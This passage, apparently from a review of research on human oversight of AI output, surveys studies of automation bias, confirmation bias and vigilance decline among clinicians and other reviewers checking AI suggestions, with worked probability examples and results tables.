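Two features of the experiment may explain the small fall. The examinations that the AI got wrong were easier for people than the ones it got right, so participants had better grounds for disagreeing. Participants also came to trust the AI less, and their average trust rating fell by 0.7 from about 4 on a five-point scale. An AI that rarely fails would not give people the same chance to learn to doubt it. The estimates are rough because each participant judged only three examinations, and many did so on a phone.

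*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial that removed the problem of case difficulty. In Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. The physicians were randomly assigned to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious clinical errors in three of the six cases. The group that received the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

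Both groups had the same cases, so the errors must have caused the difference. However, no group worked without the AI, so part of the difference may come from good advice that the second group missed rather than harm from the bad advice. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. It does show that physicians can still be misled after such a course, even when they are free to ignore the AI.

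The evidence from autism diagnosis is much thinner. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a tool that underlines behaviours described in a child's notes, matches them to the diagnostic criteria and suggests a decision. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each decided whether to refer four children for an autism evaluation, using the tool for two of them. Their decisions were right 57% of the time with the tool and 67% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

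Only 10 of the 84 decisions involved a wrong suggestion, and participants got four of those 10 right. Six of the 10 were about the same child, whose notes still included, by mistake, a sentence stating that the child had autism. The tool suggested that the child did not have autism, and four of the six participants got the decision wrong. But three of the six who read the same notes without the tool also got it wrong, so the tool's influence on this case is uncertain. Participants were about as confident after wrong suggestions as after right ones.

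| Study | Reviewers | Wrong advice | Comparison | Result with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 images | Other images, with right advice | 20–46% correct, against 80–82% |
| Hedman and colleagues | 259 doctors and students | 3 of 21 images | Same people and images, no advice | 25% correct, against 41% |
| Rainey and colleagues | 94 radiographers and students | 9 of 21 examinations | Same examinations, before advice | 57.5% correct, against 62.3% |
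| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 cases | Other physicians, same cases, error-free advice | Significantly lower reasoning score |
| Leroy and colleagues | 21 clinicians and trainees | 10 of 42 assisted decisions | Other decisions, with right advice | 40% correct, against 62.5% |

The largest effect comes from a comparison that doesn't separate bad advice from difficult cases. In the two studies that recorded people's own answers to the same images, wrong advice lowered scores by 16 and 5 points. These are still serious losses for people whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

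### What the AI does not flag

Most of these experiments gave the reviewer a wrong answer, so they tested for commission errors rather than omission errors. A false highlight directs the reviewer to a particular place, where a second look may reveal the mistake, but when the AI misses something, the reviewer has to search the rest of the image unprompted.

Sánchez reports a 2026 eye-tracking study that measured this effect. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the median reader found 71% when working alone and only 39% when working with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when using the AI, which helps explain why they missed more of them.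 In many cases they had barely looked at the suspicious area, rather than examining it and then accepting the AI's view.

The study used few readers and deliberately included many AI errors, so the 32-point loss is probably a poor estimate of the loss in everyday screening. The study does show that asking reviewers to justify their response to each alert would not prevent this kind of failure, because there is no alert to respond to.

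### What experience protects

Experienced reviewers generally do better than inexperienced ones when the AI's advice is wrong. In the mammography experiment, experience made almost no difference when the advice was right, but when it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to be correct. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, found a sharper contrast among nine readers of brain scans. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%.

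Hedman and colleagues' figures contradict their similar conclusion that the most experienced physicians "were not misled" by wrong suggestions. On the three images with wrong advice, physicians with at least 11 years of clinical work fell from 56% to 36% correct, while medical students fell from 35% to 17%. The experienced group lost slightly more points than the students and finished higher because it had started higher.

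The conclusion rests on the ratio of correct answers people abandoned to correct answers they kept. The researchers treat values above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people. The most experienced group scored 0.9, which means they gave up about 47% of their correct answers. Students scored 1.4, which means they gave up about 58%. Experience helped these physicians mostly by giving them more correct answers at the start, and made them only somewhat more likely to keep those answers.

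Radiography students also said that the AI's verdict had changed their mind in 32.7% of responses, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and radiographers' by 4.3, though both figures are based on a few dozen decisions. In the autism study, when the tool was wrong, trainees got none of their four decisions right, while fully trained clinicians got four of six right. The difference was statistically significant, but one or two different answers would have changed it greatly.

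Other kinds of expertise may not help. Among the teachers, those who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology showed clearer deference to harsh marks labelled as coming from AI. Years of teaching made no significant difference. Some of these group comparisons are imprecise, but they are not evidence that people who are comfortable with technology are better at reviewing it.

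### When following the AI is reasonable

Reviewers often do best by adopting the AI's answer. In the eardrum study, the invented AI was right on 18 of 21 images, or 86%. Participants were right 64% of the time alone and 75% with its help, although the study's tally of individual decisions implies about 70%. Either way, they would have done better by copying the AI's answer every time. In 1,530 cases the AI was right and the participant's first answer was wrong, while the reverse was true in 322.

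But a reviewer who copies every answer catches none of the AI's errors, so the organisation gains only a human sign-off from the review. Following the AI raises accuracy here only because the alternative is a less accurate person deciding alone.

A simple calculation shows what a reviewer needs in order to add something. Suppose that the question has two possible answers, the AI is right 86% of the time, the reviewer is right 64% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If they disagree, either the AI is wrong and the reviewer right, or the reverse:

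AI wrong, reviewer right: 0.14 × 0.64 = 0.090

AI right, reviewer wrong: 0.86 × 0.36 = 0.310

The chance that the AI is wrong is therefore 0.090 / (0.090 + 0.310), or about 22%, up from 14% before the disagreement. The AI is still more likely to be right. An ordinary disagreement would justify overruling the AI only if the reviewer were at least as accurate as the AI. A less accurate reviewer can still be justified in overruling it when they have strong evidence about the particular case, such as a test result the AI never received.

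The harm each mistake would do also matters. If accepting a wrong output does ten times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, the reviewer should reject whenever the chance of an error exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. A 22% chance would therefore justify rejection. The same reviewer may be right to accept a doubtful film recommendation but refuse an equally doubtful request to delete a database.

There is also good evidence that experts can defer too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information. They also treated the two as independent. This is a mistake when both draw on the same image, because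 the radiologist and the AI may misread it in the same way, so their agreement deserves less confidence than agreement between separate sources.

Physicians also gained little from a strong language model in a trial that Sánchez describes. Fifty physicians worked on complex cases with their usual resources, and one group also had GPT-4. The median reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why physicians using the model scored lower than the model alone. Some may have prompted it badly, and others may have dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, a form of confirmation bias.

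These results are compatible with the experiments on wrong advice. A reviewer who moves partway towards every AI answer will move too little when the AI is right and too far when it is wrong. Participants in the eardrum study did both. They gave up more than half of their correct answers when the advice was wrong, and their final accuracy was still below the AI's. Changing how much such reviewers trust the AI would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other.

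In an earlier version of the radiology paper, Agarwal and colleagues argued that unless radiologists' mistakes in combining information could be corrected, it would be best to assign each case either to a human or to the AI, and rarely to a human with AI assistance. Breast screening in Sweden is a strong counterexample. In a randomised trial of nearly 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two people, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. The readers may well have overlooked some cancers that the AI did not flag, but AI-supported screening still found more cancers overall.

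## Confirmation bias: how reviewers seek and weigh evidence

Confirmation bias makes a reviewer who has settled on an answer, whether the AI's or their own, less likely to discover that it is wrong. Nickerson (1998) reviews decades of experiments in *Confirmation Bias* and describes the bias as unwitting selectivity in how people gather and use evidence. Unlike a lawyer, who builds a one-sided case on purpose, people with this bias usually don't notice that they are building one. They favour evidence for beliefs they want to keep, but in many experiments people also favoured evidence for hypotheses they had no reason to care about. A reviewer with nothing to gain from approving an output may therefore still look mainly for reasons to approve it.

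Confirmation bias can affect what a reviewer chooses to check, how they interpret the result, and when they decide they have checked enough.

### Choosing what to check

The classic demonstration is a number puzzle. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The students proposed other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. They were to announce the rule only once they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule, and one never announced any.

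The most common wrong answer was "numbers increasing by two". A student with this idea might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and would hear "yes" each time, because both sets also fit the real rule, which was that the numbers increase. Trying 6, 4, 2 would not help, since it breaks both rules. Only a set that breaks the student's rule but fits the real one, such as 1, 2, 10, can expose the mistake.

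Wason compared the sets with the reasons students had written down for their choices. Students whose first announced rule was correct had tried an average of 1.79 sets that conflicted with their reasons for every one that agreed, compared with 0.24 for students whose first announced rule was wrong. Even after Wason told students that their rule was wrong, more than half of the next sets they tried still fitted it.

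Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* who reran the supplied example made a similar mistake, because the example ran without trouble whether or not the code handled refunds. But a useless test doesn't prove confirmation bias, since people may choose one because they can't think of a better one. Nickerson recounts a related objection to the number puzzle that Wetherick raised in 1962. A student who tries 3, 5, 7 may want to support "increasing by two" or to rule out "consecutive even numbers", and the numbers alone don't show which. Wason responded with further analyses and experiments, in which some participants understood the idea of trying to prove a rule false but many did not.

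Reviewers may do better than Wason's students because they usually assess an answer that someone else produced. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), undergraduates consistently tried to disprove a hypothesis when they only had to assess it, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with it. This suggests a doctor may test an AI's diagnosis more critically than their own.

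Familiar material also helps. In another of Wason's puzzles, people see four cards showing A, B, 4 and 7, and must decide which to turn over to test the claim that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would disprove the claim. Many people choose A and 4, although nothing behind the 4 could disprove it. Wason and Shapiro (1971), in *Natural and Contrived Experience in a Reasoning Problem*, found that 10 of 16 students solved a version with everyday content, compared with 2 of 16 given an abstract version.

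### Interpreting the result

Reviewers can choose a good check and still misjudge its results. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, showed 48 undergraduates, some for the death penalty and some against it, two supposed studies of whether it deters crime. One study supported each student's view and the other contradicted it. Both groups found the methods and results of the study that agreed with them more convincing, and they reported moving further apart. According to Lord and colleagues, people tend to accept confirming evidence at face value and examine contrary evidence critically.

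Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, observed this process more directly. Their participants spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker.

Later work supports the uneven weighing of evidence more strongly than it supports polarisation. In four follow-up studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found substantial bias in how people judged essays on controversial issues. But *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* reports that people with moderate views seldom became more extreme after reading mixed evidence.

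Reviewers can reasonably scrutinize contrary evidence more closely than supporting evidence. If a program has passed a hundred sound tests, a single failure may well come from a badly written test. But reviewers make a mistake when they accept a pass without asking whether the test could have failed.

Expectations can also change what people see in the same material. Nickerson describes an experiment in which two groups watched the same video of a child taking a test. The group that believed she came from a well-off family rated her performance above her grade level, while the group that believed she came from a poor family rated it below.

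People also treat evidence as support for their belief when it is equally likely whether or not they are right. In experiments with bags of coloured beads, participants became more confident about a bag's contents after drawing a colour that was just as likely if they were wrong. They considered how well the evidence fitted their belief but ignored how well it fitted the alternative.

### A worked example in odds

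The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reviewer thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that the AI's output is right, a probability of 75%. They then find evidence that is four times as likely if the output is wrong as if it is right, so the likelihood ratio for "right" is 1/4. The new odds are 3 × 1/4, or 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. A reviewer who accepts output only when it is more likely right than wrong should now reject it.

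Suppose some evidence is four times as likely if the output is wrong as if it is right. A biased reviewer might give it only half its weight. Weights of evidence add up on a logarithmic scale, and half of log 4 is log 2, so the reviewer would treat the evidence as only twice as likely if the output is wrong.

| | Odds that the output is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 3 to 1 | 75% |
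| After the evidence, at full weight | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| After the evidence, at half weight | 3 to 2 | 60% |

At 60%, the biased reviewer approves the wrong output. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would lower their estimate to 43%, but they would have to keep looking to find it.

Overrating a worthless check can do equal damage. Suppose the reviewer first runs a test that passes whether or not the output is right, but treats the pass as 2 to 1 evidence that the output is right. Their odds of 3 to 1 become 6 to 1. When they later give the contrary evidence its full weight, the odds fall to 6 to 4, which is again 60%.

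Confirmation bias means treating evidence for a belief differently from evidence against it, so an experiment has to measure how people weigh both. Someone who gives contrary evidence half the weight it deserves may not have this bias, because a cautious person might discount all evidence equally.

### Stopping too soon

In Wason's study, students whose first announced rule was correct had tried an average of 8.0 sets of numbers before announcing it, compared with 3.68 for those whose first rule was wrong. The comparison overstates the problem somewhat, because Wason had asked everyone to use as few sets as possible. Even so, most students were highly confident after a few tests that could not have proved them wrong.

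Doctors call a similar mistake premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before considering the alternatives. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that found it to be the most common error of judgement in diagnosis, and a simulation study that identified confirmation bias as a major cause. They also cite Mendel's study of psychiatrists, 13% of whom looked mainly for information that supported their first diagnosis. This made them more likely to reach the wrong diagnosis.

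Stopping early does the most harm when the reviewer stops only on a favorable result. Suppose a faulty output has a 50% chance of passing a check each time the reviewer runs it. Running the check once catches half of the faulty outputs. A reviewer who dismisses each failure as a fluke and reruns the check, stopping at the first pass or after three runs in total, catches only one in eight despite doing more checking.

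### Researching a language model's answers

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could find a language model's mistakes by researching its answers online. In the second of its two studies, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 had written a long answer to every question, and 75% of its conclusions were right. Participants knew only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

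For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer three times: before seeing the model's answer, after reading it, and after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. About half, chosen at random, also received guidance from GPT-4 that listed points to research when checking its answer. The researchers paid $17.50 per question, and the second of two waves of participants could also earn $15 for each correct answer.

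| | Accuracy with guidance | Accuracy without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| All 106 participants | 73% | 74% |
| First wave (67) | 72% | 74% |
| Second wave (39) | 75% | 74% |

The guidance made no significant difference to accuracy overall, but participants with guidance did significantly worse in the first wave. In a secondary analysis of all participants' probabilities, those with guidance improved slightly less over the course of a question. Copying the model's answer every time would have scored 75%, so participants' research gave them no advantage over trusting it.

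Participants became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, and the bonus in the second wave did not prevent this. They distinguished right from wrong answers to some extent, as the odds they gave the model's answer rose between the first and last ratings by a factor roughly twice as large when it was right as when it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, including irrelevant ones. For example, their sample question asked which of two Lojban sentences correctly translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The sentences differed in a single word, but two of the six points in the guidance concerned phrases that appeared in both. A participant who confirmed that the opening phrase meant "At the funeral, I" would have verified part of the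 model's answer but learned nothing about which sentence was right. Experts judged that only about 40% of the points in the guidance were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

The rise in confidence on wrong answers means that something went wrong in the participants' research. On a particular question, research may mislead even someone who weighs evidence correctly, but over many questions it should lower their confidence in wrong answers. The cause may not have been confirmation bias, however. Most participants were not experts, and they may have misunderstood legal or medical sources or found sources that contained the same mistake as the model. They may also have trusted the model too much, which would be automation bias.

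We would need to know how the same people's confidence changed when they did the research without seeing the model's answer to tell these explanations apart. Ten other people worked without AI and also averaged 73%, but the researchers did not assign them at random. Their scores varied widely, from 50% to 90%, so the true average for such a group could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 82%.

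### Trusting an AI that agrees

Participants in that study usually began with little idea of the answer. Professionals often have their own view, and several studies that Rosbach and colleagues review found that they favoured AI that agreed with it. Bashkirova and Krpan found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and were more willing to accept them, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. Psychologists who rated their own expertise highly were more sceptical of recommendations that differed. In a study by Nazaretsky and colleagues, teachers resisted AI recommendations that contradicted their beliefs about their students.

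Explanations did not overcome this preference. Wysocki and colleagues studied clinicians deciding whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. The clinicians used the AI's explanations to justify their first decision but stuck with that decision when the explanations contradicted it.

Rosenbacke found a more dangerous pattern among physicians assessing the risk of repeated ear infections. When the AI agreed with a physician's wrong assessment, almost nobody changed it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study. The physicians had no obvious reason to reconsider after a second source had agreed with them, so the result is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than of the harm that shared mistakes can do.

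Agreement can be a good reason for confidence. Take the reviewer from the earlier calculation, who is right 64% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and the AI that is right 86% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chances are:

Both right: 0.86 × 0.64 = 0.550

Both wrong: 0.14 × 0.36 = 0.050

When they agree, the answer is therefore right about 92% of the time (0.550 / (0.550 + 0.050)), so the reviewer should be far more confident than when working alone.

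This depends on their mistakes being independent. Suppose they are both wrong in 10% of cases rather than 5%, with the same individual accuracies. They are then both right in 60% of cases, and their shared answer is right 0.60 / 0.70, or 86% of the time. That is no better than the AI's answer alone. A reviewer who doesn't know how often the AI shares their mistakes can't tell which situation they are in.

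A preference for agreement can also distort people's choice of AI. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study that compared two equally accurate systems. Participants agreed more often with suggestions from the one that made humanlike mistakes. Such a system is poorly suited to helping a reviewer, because it tends to make mistakes where the reviewer does.

### False confirmation in pathology

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach and colleagues also studied false confirmation among the pathology staff who estimated tumour-cell percentages, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. They looked at cases where the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction, and the final estimate was off by more than five percentage points. The closer the AI's estimate was to the expert's first one, the closer the final estimate was to the AI's. For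 every extra point between the expert's first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was about 0.61 points further from the AI's.

The researchers recognised that this could happen without any preference for agreement. Suppose an expert always moves 39% of the way from their own estimate to the AI's. If the two estimates start 10 points apart, the final estimate is 6.1 points from the AI's, and if they start 20 points apart, it is 12.2 points away. This expert treats all advice alike but still produces the same figure of 0.61.

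They therefore ran a second analysis to estimate how much weight experts gave to their own first estimate and to the AI's. It included only cases where the expert's first and final estimates were both more than five points off. In the cases of close agreement, the AI's estimate also had to be more than five points off in the same direction.

| | AI within 15 points of the expert (78 cases) | AI further away (139 cases) |
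|---|---|---|
| Weight on the expert's own estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |
| Average reliance on the AI (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The researchers conclude that the experts gave more weight to advice that agreed with them, which a fixed weight cannot explain. This is the best evidence for confirmation bias in the experiment, but it is weaker than it appears in the table. When two estimates are close together, it is hard to tell which of them the final answer follows. The researchers also selected the two groups of cases with different filters, which depended partly on the final estimate, the outcome the analysis was meant to explain. The more direct measure of reliance, the share of the distance that experts moved towards the AI's estimate, differed by only 0.06 between the groups, and the researchers did not test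 whether that difference could be due to chance.

The higher confidence is also ambiguous, because the experts did not know that they and the AI were both wrong, and agreement is usually a reason to feel more certain. The AI's estimate was on the screen throughout the second round, and the experts' own estimates from two weeks earlier may not match what they would have believed just before seeing it.

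In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiment as a study of anchoring. Across all 560 assisted estimates, the experts gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier figure and 0.44 to the AI's. The researchers interpret this as a moderate anchoring effect and treat reliance on the AI as a sign of both anchoring and automation bias. But they note that moving about halfway towards independent, well-meant advice is generally rational, so we can't tell whether a weight of 0.44 reflects bias without knowing how good the advice was.

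A single set of estimates can support all these readings because the explanations often predict the same behaviour.

| Situation | Confirmation bias | Automation bias | Sound weighing of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI repeats the reviewer's own mistake | Accepts it, with more confidence | Accepts it | Usually accepts it, with more confidence |
| AI contradicts the reviewer's correct answer | Keeps own answer | Switches to the AI's | Depends on who is usually right and on the case |
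| Reviewer believes the AI's wrong answer, then finds contrary evidence | Discounts the evidence | Discounts the evidence | Becomes less confident |

The false-confirmation analysis concerns the first situation, and Recchia and colleagues' experiment mainly concerns the third. The two biases look alike in both of these, but they look different in the second, where the pathologists sometimes gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues nonetheless describe the pathologists as largely unwilling to accept contradictory advice, because they seldom switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold. This description understates the pathologists' willingness, since in many cases the AI did not contradict them.

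A cleaner experiment would record each reviewer's answer and then decide at random whether the AI agreed with it, so that agreement did not depend on the difficulty of the case. It would also give reviewers further evidence of known strength for and against their answer, and measure how much their judgment shifted in each direction.

### Time pressure

The pathologists assessed half of the images in each round under a 10-second countdown. The image blurred as time ran out, but they could still submit an estimate afterwards. Rosbach and colleagues expected the countdown to strengthen confirmation bias, because people in a hurry may fall back on what they already believe. Instead, the figure, which was 0.61 across all cases, was lower with the countdown (0.56) than without it (0.65). The researchers concluded that time pressure had weakened confirmation bias, and suggested that automation bias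 had replaced it.

The objection to the overall figure applies here too. An expert who always moves 35% of the way to the AI's estimate would produce 0.65, and one who always moves 44% of the way would produce 0.56. The change may therefore mean only that experts relied more on the AI when hurried, whether or not it agreed with them. The reanalysis in *Stuck on Suggestions* supports this simpler explanation, since the weight experts gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it.

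Greater reliance on the AI was not harmful overall, since under the countdown the experts' average error was 12.2 percentage points with the AI and 15.3 without it. They replaced a correct answer with the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. Their average error in those cases was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4, but the cases were so few and the errors so varied that the difference could easily be due to chance. A countdown on each image also imperfectly imitates a working laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of specimens still waiting.

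## How detection falls over a long session

A reviewer who catches most faults in the first ten minutes may miss many of them an hour later. People usually blame fatigue, but that word covers several conditions. Tiredness follows long effort or lost sleep, and rest relieves it. Boredom is a wish to be doing something else, and a well-rested person can feel it within minutes. Habit makes a reviewer click "approve" before reading the request, even when they are neither tired nor bored. Overload is having more to follow than one can take in. It can start in the first minute and end as soon as the work slows down.

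These conditions call for different remedies. A break should help a tired reviewer, but it may do little about habit if the next request looks like the last one. Extra duties might relieve boredom but would make overload worse. An approval log can't show which condition a reviewer was in, because each can leave the same record of missed faults.

### Mackworth's clock test

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to determine how long airborne radar operators should stay on shift. In his clock test, published in 1948, people watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second, and had to report when it skipped a step. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, it skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or in about 1% of movements.

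Participants missed many more skips after the first half hour and did not improve during the rest of the two-hour session. Those who took a 30-minute break after the first half hour recovered fully. Having to listen for a telephone while watching made another group worse overall, but their performance rose sharply after an hour, when a message urged them to try harder. Mackworth told a third group that an aircraft on a second display was entering a danger zone and that they should expect more skips, but this warning had no effect.

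Shalev concludes that people cannot sustain performance over long periods. The telephone result suggests a less absolute limit, because people who had been missing skips could still detect them once roused. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that Mackworth could also reduce or remove the decline by telling people how well they were doing.

Hundreds of laboratory studies have since found this decline, called the vigilance decrement, and in some it began within five minutes. The clock test resembles much AI review in that faults are rare. However, Mackworth's participants knew exactly what a skip looked like, whereas a reviewer often has to work out what counts as a fault.

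### Seeing less or objecting less

A reviewer who misses more faults as a session goes on may have become worse at telling faulty outputs from sound ones (lower sensitivity), or may need more evidence before objecting (a stricter criterion). Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute over these explanations to 1963, when two studies applied signal detection theory to long periods of monitoring. Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell.

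To reconcile such results, Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity declined only when items came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. For example, people must remember the usual loudness to judge whether a tone is slightly louder, but not to notice a tone inside a burst of noise. People's criterion for reporting a signal became stricter in every kind of task he tested. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity declined in most of the conditions, including many where Parasuraman's rule predicted no decline.

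Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged this evidence in 2016. People in vigilance experiments raise so few false alarms that when they become stricter, their hit rate can fall a long way but their false alarm rate can barely fall at all. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of faults and rejects 1% of sound outputs, all through accidental clicks. Later they demand more evidence and catch only 50% of faults, but the accidental clicks continue at the same rate. The formula gives a d' of 3.17 at first and 2.33 later, so the reviewer seems to have lost sensitivity even though only their criterion has changed.

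To test the idea, Thomson and colleagues had people watch a stream of words and respond to four-legged animals. For one group, they added animals without four legs, which led to more false alarms. Sensitivity appeared to fall when the researchers counted every word, but not when they compared only the four-legged animals with the other animals. In *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, Fraulini and colleagues (2017) objected to the theory and methods behind this argument. Klein and Feltmate agree that the argument left out large parts of the literature, but they accept that few false alarms can create a spurious loss of sensitivity.

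In the earlier worked example, the reviewer's hit rate could fall from 80% to 60% for several reasons, including lapses of attention.

| What has changed | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Needs more evidence to object | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| Tells faulty from sound less well | 60% | 24.4% | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Approves a quarter of outputs unread | 60% | 7.5% | 1.69 | 0.59 |

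If a reviewer approves a quarter of outputs without reading them but judges the rest as well as before, signal detection formulas still show lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion for flagging errors. This is because the formulas assume that every verdict is based on the evidence.

Researchers can separate these causes by varying how obvious the faults are. A reviewer with a stricter criterion misses more of the subtle faults but still catches the blatant ones, while a reviewer whose attention lapses misses both subtle and blatant faults. McCarley and Yamani (2021) used this method in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* and found a stricter criterion, more lapses and a loss of sensitivity. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, applied the method to existing data from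 a different task and attributed the decline to a stricter criterion and more lapses.

The strongest test so far comes from McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*. Participants judged whether two small marks were further apart than a set distance. To encourage a loss of sensitivity, the researchers embedded the marks in moving visual noise and showed 40 pairs a minute. They still found decisive evidence that sensitivity did not decline.

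Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, used a task closer to AI review, because people had to judge what numbers meant rather than how something looked. They asked 180 people to imagine being cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit readings of server activity and pressed a key if the readings as a group suggested an attack. Over 12 minutes, the estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, but participants also got better at judging the readings. The share of attacks they caught fell by only about one percentage point, which could easily have been chance.

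| Study | People | Stricter criterion | More lapses | Lower sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarley and Yamani | 99 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Román-Caballero and colleagues | 553 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gyles and colleagues | 180 | No | Yes | No, it improved |
| McCarley and colleagues | 356 | Yes | Yes | No |

Lapses are the only change that appears in all four. The results of the cybersecurity task are encouraging for people who review text or code, but the task lasted only 12 minutes, and one screen in five showed an attack. Most reviewers encounter serious faults far less often than that.

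Sensitivity may still decline over a session in some tasks. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, d' fell substantially over 18 minutes, and it fell less among people who received regular feedback on their performance. But the researchers calculated d' from hits and false alarms, so lapses could explain part of the drop. Klein and Feltmate think ruling out a loss of sensitivity in all tasks is unwarranted, and they recommend repeating the older comparisons between tasks with methods that avoid these errors.

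### Depletion, underload and the cost of effort

The most popular explanation for the decrement is resource depletion, the theory that monitoring uses up limited mental resources faster than the person can replenish them. This fits the common experience that long watches are exhausting. Wohleber and colleagues (2018) also cite See and colleagues' finding that sensitivity falls further when the task is harder, as one would expect if harder tasks use up resources faster.

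The theory is hard to test, however, because nobody can measure the supply directly. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls the theory "qualitative and vague". McCarley and colleagues found no loss of sensitivity under demanding conditions, which they regard as evidence against it. A supporter of the theory could reply that a depleted observer has more lapses, but the theory would then need to predict when and how often lapses occur.

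Underload theories hold that detection falls because monitoring offers too little to do, so the observer responds mindlessly or starts thinking about something else. A related account, resource control, holds that people keep the same attentional capacity but gradually lose control over where it goes. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe work by Schwartzman and colleagues in which performance fell as unrelated thoughts became more frequent, even over short periods. This supports a link with mind wandering, but people may also let their minds wander because they are tired.

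Other theories explain the decline as a choice, though not always a conscious one. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues proposed in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (2013) that effort feels unpleasant because it reflects the value of whatever else the mind could be doing. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues developed this idea into a formal account in which fatigue and boredom both track what a person gives up by staying on a task. On this account, a reviewer with 200 dull requests to read and a deadline for their own work would attend less and less to the requests, even though no mental resource had run out.

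Mackworth's telephone call fits this account better than it fits simple depletion, since a message can change how worthwhile a task seems but can't restore a depleted resource. Lupiáñez and colleagues also report that greater motivation and interest reduced both mind wandering and the fall in performance. *Computational underpinnings of cognitive effortful performance in short timescales* reports that about 200 people performed worse even over very short stretches of work, and uses a model to attribute the decline to their devoting fewer resources to the task. That result alone doesn't rule out depletion, since people might hold back effort because their resources are running low.

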